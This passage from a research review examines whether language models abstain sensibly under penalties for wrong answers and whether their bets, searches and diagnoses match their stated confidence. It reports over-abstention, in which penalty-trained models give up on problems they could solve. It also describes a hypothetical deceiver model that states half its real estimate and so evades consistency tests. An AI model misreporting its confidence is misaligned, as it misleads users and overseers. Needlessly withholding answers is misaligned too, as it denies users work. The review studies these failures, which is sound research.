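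On GSM8K, ignoring stated confidence could be the better policy. GPT-5-nano's stated confidence averaged 81%, but its accuracy was about 97%, and its willingness to answer fitted that accuracy better than its stated confidence did. At high penalties, its decisions agreed with the rule on only 2% of the questions, yet imposing the rule slightly lowered its normalised utility, from 0.005 to 0.002.

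### Other prompts and newer models

RiskEval's prompt may itself encourage answering, since it asks for the model's best answer and never states that the aim is to maximise the score. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) used a prompt that did state this aim in *Honesty over Accuracy*. They tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, with no penalty and with penalties of 1, 5, 25 and 100.

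On MedQA, "I don't know" was one of the listed options, but no model chose it in roughly 70,000 responses. Models also almost never abstained on GSM8K. In one GSM8K response, DeepSeek-V3 noted that the question was ambiguous, discussed the possible loss of five points and wrote that "I don't know" was the safest reply, but then gave a wrong number.

GPQA was a partial exception. GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from 4.9% without a penalty to 20.8% at a penalty of 100, and DeepSeek-V3's rose from 1.6% to 10.9%. Stated penalties can therefore lead some models to abstain more often on hard questions, though still far less often than if they answered only when at least 99% confident.

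All these models are now well behind the frontier. GPT-5-mini dates from August 2025 and Gemini 3 Flash from December 2025, whereas OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics. Greater ability alone would improve a model's results under a penalty, because the model would make fewer errors, so better results would not by themselves show that it abstains more when the penalty rises.

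Developers' measures of hallucination also don't establish whether a model adjusts to a stated penalty. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic tests the model for factual hallucinations and for honesty, which includes not guessing when confidence is low. The summary reports that this model did better than earlier Claude models on nearly every honesty measure. But a model can hallucinate less because it knows more or because it declines more often, and it could do either without responding to the penalty.

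### Putting the penalty into the reward

Mohamadi and colleagues argue that prompts cannot undo a habit created by reward training, so the reward has to change. Their method, Reinforced Hesitation, replaces the usual right-or-wrong reward with +1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. It also penalizes badly formatted replies, and leaves the rest of the training procedure unchanged.

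They first trained Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. With no penalty for wrong answers, the model answered 84% of the puzzles correctly and hardly ever abstained. With a penalty of 1, it answered 77.5% correctly and abstained on 19.5%, mostly on the harder puzzles. With a penalty of 20, training collapsed and the model abstained on everything.

They repeated the experiment with Qwen3.5-4B on the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems. They trained a separate model for each penalty and drew 16 responses to each of 2,538 test problems:

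| Penalty in training | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% | 95.8% |

Raising the penalty from 0 to 1 reduced wrong answers by 5.2 percentage points and right answers by only 0.9. Raising it from 5 to 10 reduced wrong answers by 2.5 percentage points but right answers by 19.0. Abstaining on these questions can still be the right decision, because the withheld answers were right about 88% of the time, just below the 91% threshold for a penalty of 10. At that penalty, they would have gained 19 points and lost 25 per 100 questions.

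However, models sometimes abstain from problems they could solve. On one logic puzzle, the model trained without a penalty was right every time, while the model trained with a penalty of 10 abstained in 72% of its attempts. Mohamadi and colleagues describe cases in which a high-penalty model follows a line of reasoning that led another model to the solution, but gives up shortly before the end.

### Separate models or one adjustable model

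On logic puzzles, the model trained without a penalty does best when errors carry no penalty. At a penalty of 20, its average score falls to −2.36, while the model trained with a penalty of 10 scores 0.56. On MATH the differences are smaller, and models trained with neighbouring penalties often do about equally well. Still, no single model is best at every penalty, so a developer would prefer one that could adjust to whatever penalty the user states.

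Mohamadi and colleagues tried to train a single model that adjusts to the stated penalty. For each MATH problem, they drew a penalty at random from 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10, stated it in the prompt and used it in the reward. The model abstained more at higher stated penalties, but its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 points across the separately trained models. It also did slightly worse than a model trained with a fixed penalty of 3.6, the average of the five values.

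The average matters because a model can earn a fairly good reward without using the stated penalty at all. If its answers don't depend on the penalty, its expected reward over the whole training run is

P(right) − 3.6 · P(wrong)

This equals the reward for a fixed penalty of 3.6, which has a threshold of 78%. The model can improve on this only if it learns during training to use a much higher threshold when the prompt gives a penalty of 10 than when it gives a penalty of 1. Until then, the changing penalties mostly add noise to the reward. A model trained for one penalty has only one threshold to learn, which is probably why it does better. The result shows a weakness of this training run, and a longer or better-designed one might produce a model that properly adjusts its threshold to the penalty.

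Another way to get an adjustable system is to train a model to state calibrated confidence and apply the threshold afterwards. If confidence is perfectly calibrated and the answers stay the same, this gives the same decisions as the best possible abstaining model. Mohamadi and colleagues compared their separate models with a confidence model trained on MATH using the Brier penalty of Damani and colleagues. The two approaches performed about equally when errors carried no penalty. At a penalty of 10, the confidence model got 42.7% right and 2.6% wrong, while the model trained to abstain got 62.9% right and 2.8% wrong.

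Much of the confidence model's problem came from answers with a stated confidence between 83% and 91%. These made up about 41% of its answers, and it gave them at a penalty of 5 but withheld them at a penalty of 10. About 92% of them were right, just enough to make them worth giving at a penalty of 10. The stated confidence was only slightly too low, but that put a large share of the answers below the 91% threshold. Average calibration error doesn't show whether a model has this problem.

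### Training the model or filtering its answers

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, 2026) compared training a model to abstain with filtering the answers of the unchanged model. They tested Qwen3-14B without extended reasoning on short factual questions, at thresholds of 65% and 85%, which correspond to penalties of about 1.9 and 5.7. Their utility measure is the same as RiskEval's normalised utility.

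For the first approach, they used reinforcement learning to train four versions of the model, three times each. These models had to adjust to a threshold stated in the prompt, and the two test thresholds did not appear in training. For the second, they computed P(True) for each of the original model's answers, calibrated it on 500 other questions and showed the answer only if the calibrated probability exceeded the threshold.

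They also trained a copy of the model as a separate selector. It learned from 8,000 answers marked right or wrong to predict whether an answer was correct. They calibrated its scores and applied the same thresholds. The main results on TriviaQA and NQ-Open, a set of questions from web searches, were:

| Method | TriviaQA: utility | TriviaQA: questions answered | TriviaQA: errors among answers | NQ-Open: utility |
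|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, threshold stated in prompt | −0.141 | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.279 |
| Best of the four trained versions | 0.009 | 27.6% | 22.1% | −0.023 |
| Filter using calibrated P(True) | 0.024 | 20.2% | 23.0% | −0.031 |
| Filter using the trained selector | 0.042 | 30.9% | 14.5% | −0.012 |
| Never answering | 0 | 0% | – | 0 |

On TriviaQA, the selector answered more questions than the simple filter, with a smaller share of errors. Calibration alone could not have produced this improvement, because it doesn't change which answers rank highest. The selector ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.852 compared with 0.779 for the simple filter. The difference was largest at the 85% threshold, where the simple filter showed only two of 2,000 answers and the selector showed about 21%.

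The selector's advantage only partly carried over to NQ-Open. It still ranked answers better, but it had been calibrated on TriviaQA. At the 65% threshold, only 54% of the answers it showed were correct, so never answering would have scored higher. Some apparent errors were valid answers that did not match the reference wording. Correcting the grading in a reviewed sample raised the selector's utility to near zero but did not show that it was positive.

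The comparisons between the four trained versions were inconclusive because results varied too much between training runs. In one version, the reward depended on the threshold stated in the prompt, while another used the same prompts but always based the reward on a threshold of 75%. Raising the stated threshold from 65% to 85% reduced the share of questions answered by about two percentage points in both, so there is no sign that tying the reward to the stated threshold taught the model to adjust to it.

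Terven and colleagues identify one possible cause. The training method compares each sampled response with others to the same question. A right answer scores 1 − τ and a wrong one −τ, where τ is the threshold, so the difference is always 1. If every response in the group is an answer, the threshold cancels out and the model learns nothing about when to abstain. The model must produce some abstentions before training can reinforce them.

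These results do not contradict those of Mohamadi and colleagues. Their successful models each learned one penalty from thousands of problems, while each version that Terven and colleagues trained had to handle several thresholds after seeing only 504 questions. The selector had 2,000 training questions, so comparing it with those versions was uneven too. Both studies found it hard to train one model that adjusts to a stated penalty. A developer who needs an adjustable system can keep the threshold outside the model, provided the confidence score is accurate near the threshold and on the kind of questions users ask.

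### Questions that have no right answer

All the penalty tests above use questions with a correct answer, but users also ask questions that nobody can answer or that rest on a false premise. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, tested whether the same confidence score can detect both wrong answers and unanswerable questions in five models of 2 to 14 billion parameters. Simple classifiers trained on the token probabilities of the models' answers separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.84, but answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.67.

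Classifiers trained on the models' internal activations were much better at recognising unanswerable questions, with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99. Most of this came from differences in wording between answerable and unanswerable questions, since the words alone gave 0.87. On real questions from Reddit, some of which contained false premises, the words alone gave 0.59, classifiers using activations reached 0.69 to 0.73, and those using token probabilities reached only 0.50 to 0.58.

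A penalty for wrong answers therefore addresses only part of the decision to abstain. A model could follow the threshold rule exactly and still accept a false premise, because it may be confident in its answer. Asking models to check premises did not solve the problem, because they then challenged sound premises as well as false ones. When Wagner used the activation classifier to choose which questions got the premise-checking prompt, the share of justified challenges tripled.

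## Whether bets, searches and diagnoses match stated beliefs

Besides abstaining under a penalty, a model can bet on an event, search for an answer, keep or drop an answer when a user objects, or diagnose an illness. These choices also depend on how sure the model is, so they should match its stated confidence if that confidence reflects the uncertainty it acts on.

The philosopher Frank Ramsey argued in *Truth and probability* (1931) that the odds people accept on bets can measure their degrees of belief. Someone who will pay at most 70 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains believes to degree 0.7 that it will rain. According to Bradley (2004), in *Ramsey’s Representation Theorem*, Ramsey felt that partial belief would be an indefinite notion unless one could say, at least in principle, how to measure it. Savage later derived degrees of belief from a person's whole pattern of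 preferences.

### Belief and preference in one choice

A choice depends on preferences as well as beliefs, so it doesn't by itself reveal the probability behind it. Suppose a model gives a patient a 30% chance of heart disease and then diagnoses heart disease. It may be acting on the 30% and treating a missed case as more than 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm, which puts the threshold for a diagnosis below 30%. Or it may be treating the two errors as equally bad and acting on an unstated probability above 50%.

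Ramsey's solution uses propositions that people do not care about in themselves, such as how a coin lands. Suppose someone prefers a holiday to a book, but does not mind whether heads brings the holiday and tails the book or the other way round. Their degree of belief in heads must be one half, however much they prefer the holiday. Their choices between further gambles can then be used to work out how much they value each prize, and from that how strongly they believe other propositions.

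Inferring a language model's beliefs from its choices requires the model to have stable preferences, which researchers cannot take for granted. They can instead tell the model which payoffs to pursue and assume that it does so, or look for patterns that should hold whatever its preferences are.

### Bets against a crowd forecast

In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) tested seven models: GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, and three smaller open models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. They gave each model $100 to bet on Yes or No at a given market price and told it to maximise either its expected money (linear utility) or the expected logarithm of its money (logarithmic utility).

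If p is the probability of Yes and m is its price, the best side under both rules is Yes when p is above m and No when p is below m. With linear utility, the model should stake the full $100. With logarithmic utility, the best stake on Yes is a fraction of its capital known as the Kelly criterion:

(p − m) / (1 − m)

At a probability of 0.80 and a price of 0.45, this is 0.35/0.55, or about $64.

As a check, Pal and colleagues first had the models bet on a fair coin, with the price of heads set at 0.25 or 0.75. Six of the seven models always chose the right side, and GPT-4o and both Gemini models also got every stake right. The seventh, Gemma, chose the wrong side in two of four settings. One worked example in the published prompt wrongly gives a stake of $13.30 on No, where the formula gives $40, so the side of a bet is a more reliable measure here than its size.

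The main experiment used 366 questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. All the questions opened after the models' training data ended. The crowd's forecast served as the market price. The researchers measured each model's belief separately, either from the probabilities of the tokens for true and false or by asking the model to state a probability. In the betting prompt, they described the market as inefficient and instructed the model to form its own estimate first.

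Models bet on the side their elicited beliefs favoured at most 79% of the time, under either payoff rule and with either measure of belief. The GPT models bet on the wrong side more than half the time, although they had not made this mistake with the coin. With logarithmic utility, most models' bets were on average further from the best bet than a bet of zero would have been. Yet each model chose the same side under linear and logarithmic utility about 90% of the time.

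### Whether the price changed the models' beliefs

One objection is that the models saw the crowd's forecast only when they bet. A sensible forecaster who says 80% and then learns that the crowd says 45% might lower the estimate, in which case the bet should not match the original 80%.

This can explain smaller bets but not reversed ones. Suppose the model moves a share w of the way from its belief to the price. Its new belief differs from the price by

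(1 − w)(p − m)

This has the same sign as p − m whenever w is less than 1. If the model moves halfway, from 0.80 to 0.625, the best logarithmic stake falls from $64 to $32 but stays on Yes, and the linear stake does not change.

The objection works only if models adopt the price completely or move their estimates past it. A model that adopts the price has no reason to prefer either side, but the prompt required a bet, so it would choose arbitrarily. Adopting the price would contradict the instruction to form its own estimate, though models do not always follow instructions.

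Random variation between estimates is another possible cause. If the estimate behind the bet differs from the elicited one by a random amount with a standard deviation of 10 points, a belief 5 points above the price leads to a bet on the wrong side 31% of the time, and a belief 30 points above does so about 0.1% of the time. Such noise can lower the match rate towards 50% but not below it, so it does not explain the GPT models' match rates.

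A match rate below 50% suggests a systematic cause. Models may be betting on the outcome that seems likelier instead of the one that is underpriced. A model that gives Yes a 70% chance when the price is 85% should bet on No, but it may bet on Yes because it thinks Yes is likelier. The coin toss could not reveal this mistake, because neither side of a fair coin is likelier. Models may also be copying the worked example in the published Metaculus prompt, in which the trader's estimate is ten points above the price and the bet is on Yes. A model that did this would bet on Yes whatever it believed. Either habit would make a model's bets agree across the two payoff rules but not with its elicited belief, which is the pattern in the data.

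### Searching and giving way to a user

Two other experiments by Pal and colleagues did not assume a particular threshold. In one, the models answered 400 trivia questions, then were given the same questions with a search tool. The prompt described the tool as reliably correct and said to use it only when unsure. Models may differ in how unsure they must be before they search, so the researchers tested only whether a model searched less often on questions where its confidence was higher.

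The questions were sorted into ten groups by confidence, and the rank correlation was calculated between confidence and the share of questions answered without searching. A score of +1 means the share rises with each step up in confidence, and 0 means no relation. Most scores were positive but well below 1. Mistral's stated confidence and Llama's token probabilities had almost no relation to whether the models searched.

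In the other experiment, the user told the model that its answer was incorrect. A model acting on its confidence should keep the answers it is sure of and reconsider the others. The table gives average scores over four sets of questions, covering code, short facts, graduate-level science and mathematics:

| Model | Score using token probability | Score using sampling confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.88 | – |
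| GPT-4o | 0.84 | – |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.56 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.44 | – |
| Mistral Small | 0.42 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.59 |

The GPT models did best here, although they had bet against their beliefs more than half the time. So a model that is consistent in one kind of choice may not be consistent in another.

The result also depends heavily on how the researchers measured confidence. On SimpleQA, Llama scored −0.89 with token probability, meaning that it gave way most on the answers with the highest token probability. With sampling confidence it scored +0.64, meaning that it tended to give way more on answers with lower confidence. Llama's behaviour was the same in both cases, so at least one of the measures was a poor guide to whatever governed it.

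These scores use only the order of the ten groups. A model gets a perfect +1 if it answers without searching on 50% of the questions in the lowest group and that share rises by one point per group to 59% in the highest, even though its confidence barely affects its behaviour. If nearly all confidences are close to 100%, as post-trained models' token probabilities often are, the groups hardly differ and their order may be mostly noise.

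A prompt requiring the three open models to add a percentage confidence to their first answer raised their average score by 0.19 with sampling confidence but by only 0.01 with token probability. Most of the improvement came from the science questions.

### Accuracy and calibration as predictors of consistency

Pal and colleagues then compared the models to see whether more accurate or better calibrated ones acted more consistently. Consistency had an average rank correlation of 0.51 with task performance and 0.17 with calibration across the experiments and measures of confidence. They conclude that consistency between belief and action is largely separate from calibration, and that researchers should measure consistency directly.

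Stated confidence can be calibrated without explaining a model's choices. A forecaster that always says 60% is perfectly calibrated if it is right 60% of the time, but because the figure is the same for every question, it cannot explain why the forecaster searches on one question and not on another.

These correlations are weak evidence, however, because they come from at most seven models. With seven models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be significant at the 5% level, and only one of the 16 correlations behind these averages did. The correlations with calibration ranged from −0.46 (linear bets, token probabilities) to 0.69 (searching, stated confidence), so an average of 0.17 doesn't rule out a fairly strong relation in some tasks.

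A comparison of the three measures of confidence has a similar problem. Stated confidence and sampling confidence had nearly the same calibration error (0.127 and 0.117), but their average consistency scores were 0.36 and 0.61. The difference in consistency may come from the tasks, because Pal and colleagues used stated confidence only for bets and searches, and sampling confidence only for user challenges.

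The researchers offer two explanations for the mismatches and consider both plausible. The measures may miss the belief that a model acts on, or the model may have no fixed confidence that governs all its choices.

### Tests that hold for any preferences

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked what must be true of anyone's choices if they act on a stated belief, whatever their preferences and even if they choose somewhat at random. This approach does not assume any payoffs.

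In their definition, an agent has a utility for each combination of action and outcome, and it picks the action probabilities q that maximise

Σ q(a) · EU(a) − C(q)

Here EU(a) is the expected utility of action a under the agent's belief, and C is a convex function that can keep the agent from always taking the best action. Many kinds of imperfect choice fit this form. For example, if C is the KL divergence from a default policy, the formula has the same structure as the reward-training objective with a KL penalty.

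Two testable conditions follow. Yamin and colleagues call the first sufficiency, meaning that the stated belief should contain all the information about the outcome that affects the agent's choice. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of illness, then diagnoses 40 as ill and 60 as healthy. If its choices depend only on the 30%, the split between the groups is random, and illness should be equally common in both. If 20 of the 40 are ill but only 10 of the 60, the choices contain information missing from the model's stated probability. The test works even if the 30% is inaccurate.

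The other condition is monotonicity, meaning that choices should shift towards actions better suited to illness as the stated probability of illness rises. There are three possible actions: diagnosing illness, diagnosing health and deferring. The test is whether each action can be given a score between 0 and 1 such that the average score rises with the stated probability. It uses scores because deferring may be most common at middling probabilities, so the share of each action need not steadily rise or fall. Suppose diagnosing health scores 0, deferring 0.5 and diagnosing illness 1. If the shares of these actions are 80%, 20% and 0% at low probabilities and 10%, 30% and 60% at high ones, the average score rises from 0.10 to 0.75.

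### Results on four diagnosis tasks

The four tasks concerned structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in crying infants. Each was tested with GPT-5 at high reasoning, GPT-5 at minimal reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout, giving 16 pairs of model and task. For each task, the researchers took 200 patient descriptions and ran each five times. They asked for the probability and the decision in separate conversations so that the model could not adjust one answer to fit the other.

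| Test | What should hold if stated beliefs guide choices | Result for 16 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Once the stated belief is known, the action should not help predict who is ill | All 16 fail by one measure |
| Monotonicity | As the stated belief rises, choices should shift towards actions suited to illness | 9 pass strictly, 6 pass weakly, 1 fails |

All 16 pairs fail on conditional mutual information, a measure that is zero when the action adds no information about illness beyond the stated belief. A value above zero shows that the action adds some information, but its size is hard to interpret. Yamin and colleagues therefore also trained one statistical model to predict illness from the stated belief and another to predict it from the belief and the action together, then compared the models' squared errors on held-out patients.

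| Model | Average reduction in error from adding the action | Average monotonicity margin |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 0.063 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 0.112 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 0.052 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 0.074 |

If the error is 0.20 using the belief alone, a gain of 5% lowers it to 0.19 and a gain of 15% lowers it to 0.17. The gains varied widely around the averages. On heart disease, the gain was between 10% and 22% for every model, including GPT-5. On diabetes, it was about 30% for Llama and less than 1% for the others. The 95% interval for the gain lay above zero in only 8 of the 16 pairs, so the evidence of failure is much less uniform on this measure.

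The monotonicity margin is the smallest rise in the average score from one group of stated beliefs to the next, so a positive margin means the score rises at every step. Llama narrowly failed the test on fever, with a margin of −0.011. Its average margin was larger than GPT-5's, although it did much worse on sufficiency. Llama's choices generally moved with its stated beliefs, but those beliefs left out much of the information in its choices.

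### Why a stated belief can leave information out

According to Yamin and colleagues, an agent that fails the sufficiency test has information that its stated beliefs leave out. This could happen if post-training distorts the figures a model writes without changing the basis for its choices.

A simpler explanation is that stated beliefs are noisy. When the researchers repeated the same question, the stated probability varied with an average standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. Suppose a model's answers average 20% for one patient and 40% for another. It may give 30% for both on one occasion, yet correctly treat the second patient as more likely to be ill in a separate decision. The decision then adds information, even without any concealment, because a single stated probability is an imprecise measure of the model's usual estimate.

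A model can also fail the test because of its preferences. The definition requires an agent's utility to depend only on the action and the outcome. Suppose a model considers a missed diagnosis worse in older patients, and so diagnoses them more readily at the same stated probability. If its stated probabilities are also too low for older patients, its diagnoses will help predict who is ill, and it will fail even though it is acting on what it stated. Yamin and colleagues chose the restriction on utility deliberately, because if utility could depend on every detail of a case, any behaviour would count as rational and there would be nothing to test.

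Miscalibration does not explain the failures. All 16 pairs still failed after the researchers recalibrated the stated beliefs with isotonic regression, and the measured dependence between action and illness increased in 15 of them. This is unsurprising, because recalibration can't separate two patients if the model put both at 30%, and it gives the same figure to patients who had different ones wherever the fitted curve is flat.

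Consistency between beliefs and actions also differs from consistency among beliefs. A patient's overall probability of illness should equal the average of the probabilities given each possible test result, weighted by how likely each result is. The language models typically violated this rule by much more than a statistical model trained on the true probabilities did. Models that did well on the other two tests did not always do well on this one.

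### What passing the tests would leave open

Yamin and colleagues prove that if a model passes both tests, its choices are indistinguishable from those of some near-rational agent who holds the stated belief. They say that passing leaves the belief report unrefuted but doesn't prove it, and that the tests would not detect a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver.

For example, suppose a model acts on its real estimate but always states half of it, so that it says 30% when it acts on 60%. The halved figure contains the same information, so the model passes the sufficiency test. The figure also rises whenever the real estimate does, so the model passes the monotonicity test. To an observer who doesn't know the model's preferences, the model looks like an honest agent with a lower threshold for diagnosing illness.

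A model with perverse preferences, which diagnosed illness *less* often as its stated probability of illness rose, could pass the monotonicity test, because the test uses the data to determine which actions suit illness. A model that chose actions and stated probabilities at random would pass the sufficiency test, because its actions would contain no information about the patient.

In *Probability and Partial Belief*, a note from 1929, Ramsey replaced his earlier psychological reading of subjective probability with a condition for acting consistently to maximise expected utility. Yamin and colleagues test something close to this condition. Whether satisfying it is enough to count as having a belief is a philosophical question.

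### Why the two studies sound so different

Pal and colleagues report a significant gap between belief and action, while Yamin and colleagues find only small discrepancies in the strongest models. The results differ partly because the studies tested different models. The first used GPT-4o and open models as small as 8 billion parameters, while the second included GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, which reason before they answer.

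Betting also takes more steps than diagnosis. To make a diagnosis from a short list of symptoms, the model has to form an estimate and make a decision. To bet, it has to form an estimate, compare it with a price and choose the right side, while seeing a forecast that may disagree with its own.

The assumed payoffs probably matter most. Pal and colleagues count a bet as inconsistent when it falls on the wrong side of a threshold set by the price. Yamin and colleagues allow each model any threshold, provided its choices shift consistently. A model that diagnosed illness only at probabilities above 90% could pass their tests but would fail a test with a stated threshold of 50%. Yamin and colleagues' milder conclusion therefore comes partly from a more permissive standard, although the sufficiency test is demanding in other respects.

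### The same decision framed in three ways

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026), a later paper from the same line of research, used stated payoffs with several prompts per case instead of one. It treats a belief as a hidden number that each of a model's answers reflects with some noise. Smolin and Wilder gave nine models 16 prompts about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a social deduction game and predicting the results of social science experiments.

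In three prompts the model had to give a probability in some form, and in the other 13 it had to make a decision. Twelve of the decisions were versions of the same problem in three framings. For example, a model should act above a probability of 20% if the prompt gives that threshold, if a missed case is four times as bad as a false alarm, or if a bet wins four points when the event occurs and loses one when it does not. If r is the ratio of the harm from a missed case to the harm from a false alarm, or of the points won to the points lost, the threshold is 1/(r + 1).

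For the most capable models, one hidden number per case predicted the answers well. Predicting the decisions from the probability reports, or the reverse, gave a concordance index (a generalisation of AUROC) of 0.80 to 0.95. A single stated probability achieved over 90% of the above-chance predictive performance of all the other answers combined. For weak models, a stated probability was a much poorer summary of their answers.

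Weaker models also acted at different probabilities depending on the framing, and often required a higher probability when the decision was a bet. Smolin and Wilder point out that this could reflect risk aversion, which is a preference, rather than an incoherent belief. These effects were largely absent in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model they tested this way, which also acted at probabilities closest to the instructed ones. That model is therefore less likely to be stating half of its real estimate, since doing so would make it act at the wrong stated probabilities.

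The result is good evidence that language models need not have the mismatches found in older models. But it covers only thresholds between 5% and 33%, where a model should act even when the event is unlikely. The abstention tests that models failed most clearly used thresholds above 90%, and a model that follows its beliefs at low thresholds could still answer too readily at high ones.

### Reasoning between belief and action

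Pal and colleagues and Yamin and colleagues both elicited beliefs and actions in separate conversations, so a model may have reasoned differently each time. Smolin and Wilder measured how much such differences affect stated probabilities in Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek-V3.2. They had each model write five separate pieces of reasoning about a case, then drew five probabilities after each one. Differences between the pieces of reasoning typically accounted for about half of the variation in the stated probability for a case.

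Probabilities and decisions generally predicted each other better when both came after the same reasoning. Some of the apparent gap between belief and action therefore comes from comparing two separate runs, in each of which the model may have acted on the estimate it reached in that run.

Reasoning can also bring a model's actions closer to its beliefs without making the beliefs more precise. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, in a small maze with a key, a locked door and a goal. They estimated the model's beliefs about its situation from its internal activations and inferred its preferences from its moves. They then used those preferences to calculate how much less valuable each move was than the best move under the estimated belief.

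The average loss was 0.467 when the model had to move immediately and 0.268 after it had reasoned, even though its estimated beliefs became less certain. This comparison is not very reliable, because the inferred preferences predicted only 29% of moves before reasoning and 45% after it, while guessing among the four directions would predict 25%. The higher loss before reasoning may partly reflect a poor description of what the model was trying to do.

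Okcu and colleagues also describe three moves that are easier to interpret. In each, the model chose to move into a wall, even though it correctly said, when asked separately, that a wall blocked that direction. Walking into a wall leaves the model where it was, so no plausible preference for reaching the goal explains the choice. These examples were hand-picked, so they do not show how often such mistakes occur.

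## Calibration on events that are uncertain in themselves

Most of the tests so far used questions with a settled answer. A model that is 60% sure who directed a film could become certain by looking it up, but nothing it could read would justify being more than 50% sure that the next toss of a fair coin will land heads. Statisticians call doubt about a settled fact epistemic uncertainty, and chance in the event itself aleatoric uncertainty. Forecasts of real events, such as a company going public this year, usually involve both.

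### The answer "50%" and the answer "heads"

A model asked for the probability that a fair coin lands heads should write "50%", and it should give that text a token probability near 1 because the answer is correct. The two numbers are consistent because the token probability is about the answer, while the 50% is about the coin.

The token probability of "heads" is a different quantity from the probability the model assigns to a coin landing heads. If a user asks the model to simulate a fair coin flip, the token probability should be 0.5. If the user asks it to guess the result of a fair flip, always writing "heads" is right half the time, which is as good as any other policy. In that case, a token probability of 1 doesn't mean the model assigns a probability of 1 to the coin landing heads.

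Toney-Wails and Wails (2025), in *Certain but not Probable?*, gave GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek model ten tasks of this kind, with five samples for each version of the prompt. One version simply asked for the result, and the other specified a fair coin or a uniformly random choice. The table gives the average token probability of the models' answers, without and then with that instruction:

| Task | Probability if random | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek |
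|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a coin | 0.50 | 1.00, 0.999 | 1.00, 0.998 |
| Roll a die | 0.17 | 0.96, 0.92 | 0.30, 0.59 |
| Pick a playing card | 0.02 | 0.40, 0.13 | 0.60, 0.99 |
| Pick a Shakespeare play | 0.03 | 0.66, 0.20 | 0.98, 0.40 |

Both models answered "heads" every time. Asking DeepSeek for a random card made it more likely to repeat itself, and it chose the seven of hearts in every sample. Yet in example conversations, both models described the odds correctly. Their token probabilities for the outcomes were therefore a poor guide to the odds they could state.

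Some of the figures are doubtful. DeepSeek rolled a 4 in all ten samples. At the reported probabilities, that should happen at most about once in 5,600 sets of ten, so the service may not have sampled from those probabilities.

In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave open chat models either a list of past tosses of a coin of unknown bias or a statement about the coin. They then compared the token probability of heads as the next toss with the model's stated estimate. In Llama-3.1-8B, the token probability rose by 0.74 points for each point of increase in the share of heads in a list of 64 tosses, but by only 0.01 points for each point of increase in a rate given in a statement. By contrast, the stated estimates of the three smallest models followed statements much more closely than lists. A larger model's stated estimates followed the list almost perfectly.

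The same stated probability can also rest on different amounts of evidence. An ideal observer who starts with no view about a coin's bias says 50% after one head in two tosses, and also after 20 heads in 40. If the next toss is heads, the estimate rises to 60% in the first case and 51% in the second. Across nine models, a list of 64 tosses had the same weight as 20 to 53 new tosses, and a summary of the same 64 tosses had the same weight as 9 to 151. When the models first wrote out the counts in their reasoning, both forms had the same weight as 58 to 67 new tosses. Calibration scores for single forecasts do not measure how much weight a model gives to earlier evidence.

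### Risk scores for individual people

In *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) tested 17 models on US census data. In the main task, a model received ten facts about a person and predicted whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. People with the same ten facts can have different incomes, so even the best possible predictor would often give a probability far from both 0 and 1.

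The researchers measured the token probabilities of two lettered options and separately had the models state a number. Here AUROC measures how well the scores separate high earners from low earners, instead of right answers from wrong ones.

| Model | Token probability: ECE, AUROC | Stated probability: ECE, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, base | 0.20, 0.86 | 0.27, 0.82 |
| Llama 3 70B, instruction-tuned | 0.27, 0.86 | 0.25, 0.84 |
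| Mixtral 8x22B, base | 0.17, 0.85 | 0.13, 0.82 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, instruction-tuned | 0.21, 0.85 | 0.11, 0.84 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.24, 0.85 | 0.05, 0.83 |

The base models' token probabilities clustered around 0.5, while the instruction-tuned models' were often near 0 or 1. The base Llama model was underconfident by 7 points on average, and the tuned version was overconfident by 22. Removing facts from the description lowered the confidence of both versions of Mixtral 8x7B, but the tuned version's scores stayed much more spread out.

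These comparisons also include AUROC, which most before-and-after studies of post-training do not report. Post-training increased the calibration error of the token probabilities in six of the eight pairs of models, but AUROC stayed the same or rose in all eight. On this task, post-training made the scores more extreme without making them worse at ranking people.

In later work, Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models were nearly always well calibrated when they answered quiz questions directly. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that stated percentages were less well calibrated than option probabilities on MMLU, in both base and chat models. These results do not support a general rule that base models are underconfident or that stated numbers are better calibrated than option probabilities. The census questions used an unfamiliar format with no worked examples, which may explain some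 of the base models' underconfidence.

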